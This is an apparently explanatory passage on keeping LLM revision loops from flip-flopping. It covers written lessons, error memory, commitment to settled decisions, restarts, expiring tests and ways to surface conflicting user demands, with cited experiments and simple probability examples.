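A written lesson is advice rather than a ban, so the model can ignore it. In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model reflects in words on each failed attempt and reads those reflections before the next one. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Reflexion's creators called this "verbal reinforcement learning" because the model's memory changes while its weights stay the same. Lessons can cover failures that no program could turn into a test. In the CyberCorrect tests, however, Reflexion returned to earlier answers almost as often as Self-Refine.

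Later systems make the lessons shorter and more specific. *LYNX* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries. After each failure, the system summarizes the older history and adds only the latest query and its error. Without this step, the history could exceed 40,000 tokens.

LYNX also compares each error with the previous one. If the error has changed, it records the last correction as one that worked. If essentially the same error comes back, it tells the model to try a different approach. This resembles a tabu list but relies on the model to follow the instruction. With DeepSeek V3, the system correctly answered 35.45 per cent of the questions in a difficult test, compared with 27.36 per cent without this memory. The version without memory lacked both the summary and the error analysis, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

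Lessons may work best alongside a strict check. In Chen and colleagues' system, the check kept bad versions out, and written explanations of earlier failures helped the model find one that would pass, raising the success rate of retries from 23 to 53 per cent.

### Closing a decision until something changes

People also settle questions and then stop discussing them. Someone might decide that a letter will be formal and not reconsider without a good reason. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions settle questions in this way, since people with limited time can't weigh every option again at every step. Cohen and Levesque made the idea precise in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) by describing an agent's commitment in terms of when it can drop a goal. A correction loop would therefore have to store the decision, the reason for it and the conditions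 for reopening it.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested when agents do better by sticking to a plan. Their simulated agents scored points by reaching holes that kept appearing and disappearing on a grid. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, while cautious ones reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they spent less time planning. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

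In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated world, where agents also had to refuel and could choose between different tiles to fill a hole. The tests covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. As the world changed faster, the most committed agents' advantage over the least committed grew and then shrank, but it never became negative. At the slowest and fastest settings, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

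According to Pollack, commitment matters little in a slow world, where there are few new options and plenty of time to consider them. As the pace increases, stopping to think does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity. The two experiments gave different results for very fast worlds, possibly because they implemented commitment differently. Pollack's version allows a new option to interrupt a plan if it looks important enough.

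For a correction loop, the pace of change is how often the facts or the person's wishes change between rounds. They probably change little while someone edits a letter for an afternoon, so most decisions can stay closed. A report that takes six months needs more chances to reopen decisions. The comparison with these experiments is loose, though, because their agents lost points by wasting time, not by going back and forth.

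A loop also needs a rule for what counts as a good reason. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to a settled choice in a share $q$ of rounds, independently each time. If one objection is enough to reopen the choice, this happens every $1/q$ rounds on average. If it takes two in a row, the average wait is

$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

If a critic objects by mistake with probability $q = 0.1$ each round, requiring two objections in a row before reversing a decision lengthens the average wait for a mistaken reversal from 10 rounds to 110, while a real change of mind takes effect only one round later. This doesn't work against a critic that makes the same mistake every time, so the record should also include the reason for the decision. That way, an objection the person has already answered can't reopen it.

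### Which device treats which cause

The devices treat different causes, so a loop may need several of them:

| Cause of the swinging | Device | What it guarantees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | List of outputs not to revisit | No cycle shorter than the list | The loop gets stuck |
| Forgetting | Growing set of tests | No loss of anything the tests measure | A wrong test blocks good drafts |
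| Forgetting | Written lessons | Nothing | The model ignores them |
| Over-correction | Best version so far, with rollback | The stored score never falls | The loop can't pass through a worse draft to a better one |
| Over-correction | Limit on the size of each change | No large change in one round | It blocks rewrites that are needed |
| Unreliable critic | Acceptance margin on stored scores | At most (score range)/$d$ changes | A lucky score blocks better drafts |
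| Unreliable critic, or no single best output | Decision closed until a stated condition holds | The choice stays settled until then | The decision goes stale |
| No single best output | Rule against accepting anything worse than an option turned down earlier | No gradual slide to a worse draft | The loop can still alternate between unranked drafts |

### Locking in a mistake

Most of these devices let earlier rounds constrain later ones, so an early mistake can last. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that a wrong assumption can survive many rounds while the wording around it improves. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* raises the same concern about visual puzzles, where the first plausible pattern is often misleading.

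Liu and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. For one theorem, they took ten failed proofs and revised each in five separate runs of up to 32 rounds. Some of the proofs usually became correct within a few rounds, while others rarely did.

One remedy is to start again after the judge rejects a set number of revisions in a row. One system proved 60 per cent of a set of theorems when that limit was a quarter of the maximum number of rounds, and 48 per cent when it was a twelfth. Restarting too early discards drafts that a few more revisions would have fixed.

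Permanent tests become riskier as they accumulate. Suppose each new test has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that excludes every acceptable draft. After 30 tests, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

A loop with a growing set of tests therefore needs a way to remove one.

In Chen and colleagues' system, anchors for the most important safeguards never expire. The others expire after 5 or 10 rounds, but the countdown restarts whenever the safeguard is still in the code. This avoids the problem with fading records, where the system gives a request less weight because it has already met it. A similar rule could protect a letter's mention of a deadline for as long as the mention is there. The rule would keep protecting the mention even after someone had cancelled the deadline, so the person needs to be able to delete the rule. Chen and colleagues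 leave to future work a way for developers to review and override anchors.

### When the record shows a conflict

Sometimes no draft can meet every demand on record. If a letter must have at most 100 words and at least 150, a loop that tests each draft against all past demands will reject every draft. This is better than alternating forever, because the rejections reveal a conflict that a memoryless loop would leave unnoticed, but the person still doesn't have a letter.

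If a program can check the demands, it can often find the conflict by removing one demand at a time and testing whether any draft could meet the rest. If there is only one conflict, the demands that clash are exactly those whose removal makes the rest possible to meet. Here, removing either word limit resolves the conflict, but removing the demand for a formal tone doesn't.

Demands such as "warmer" and "more professional" are harder to check for conflict, and alternating complaints don't prove that one exists. The person can usually tell whether the two conflict, so it makes sense to ask after a few alternations instead of waiting for proof.

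The question should show both demands and a separate draft that meets each one. Asking only which draft the person prefers would settle this letter, but it would leave the conflicting demands on record and could miss a better solution. The person may have wanted 100 words so that the text would fit on a card, and 150 so that it could thank everyone by name. If so, 150 words in smaller type would meet both needs.

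If two drafts are both acceptable, the loop can keep the one it has without asking. If several people disagree, they first have to agree on who decides or how to vote. Once someone has chosen, the loop should store the choice with its reason and delete the demand that lost. Otherwise a letter cut to 100 words will fail the old test for 150 words in the next round.
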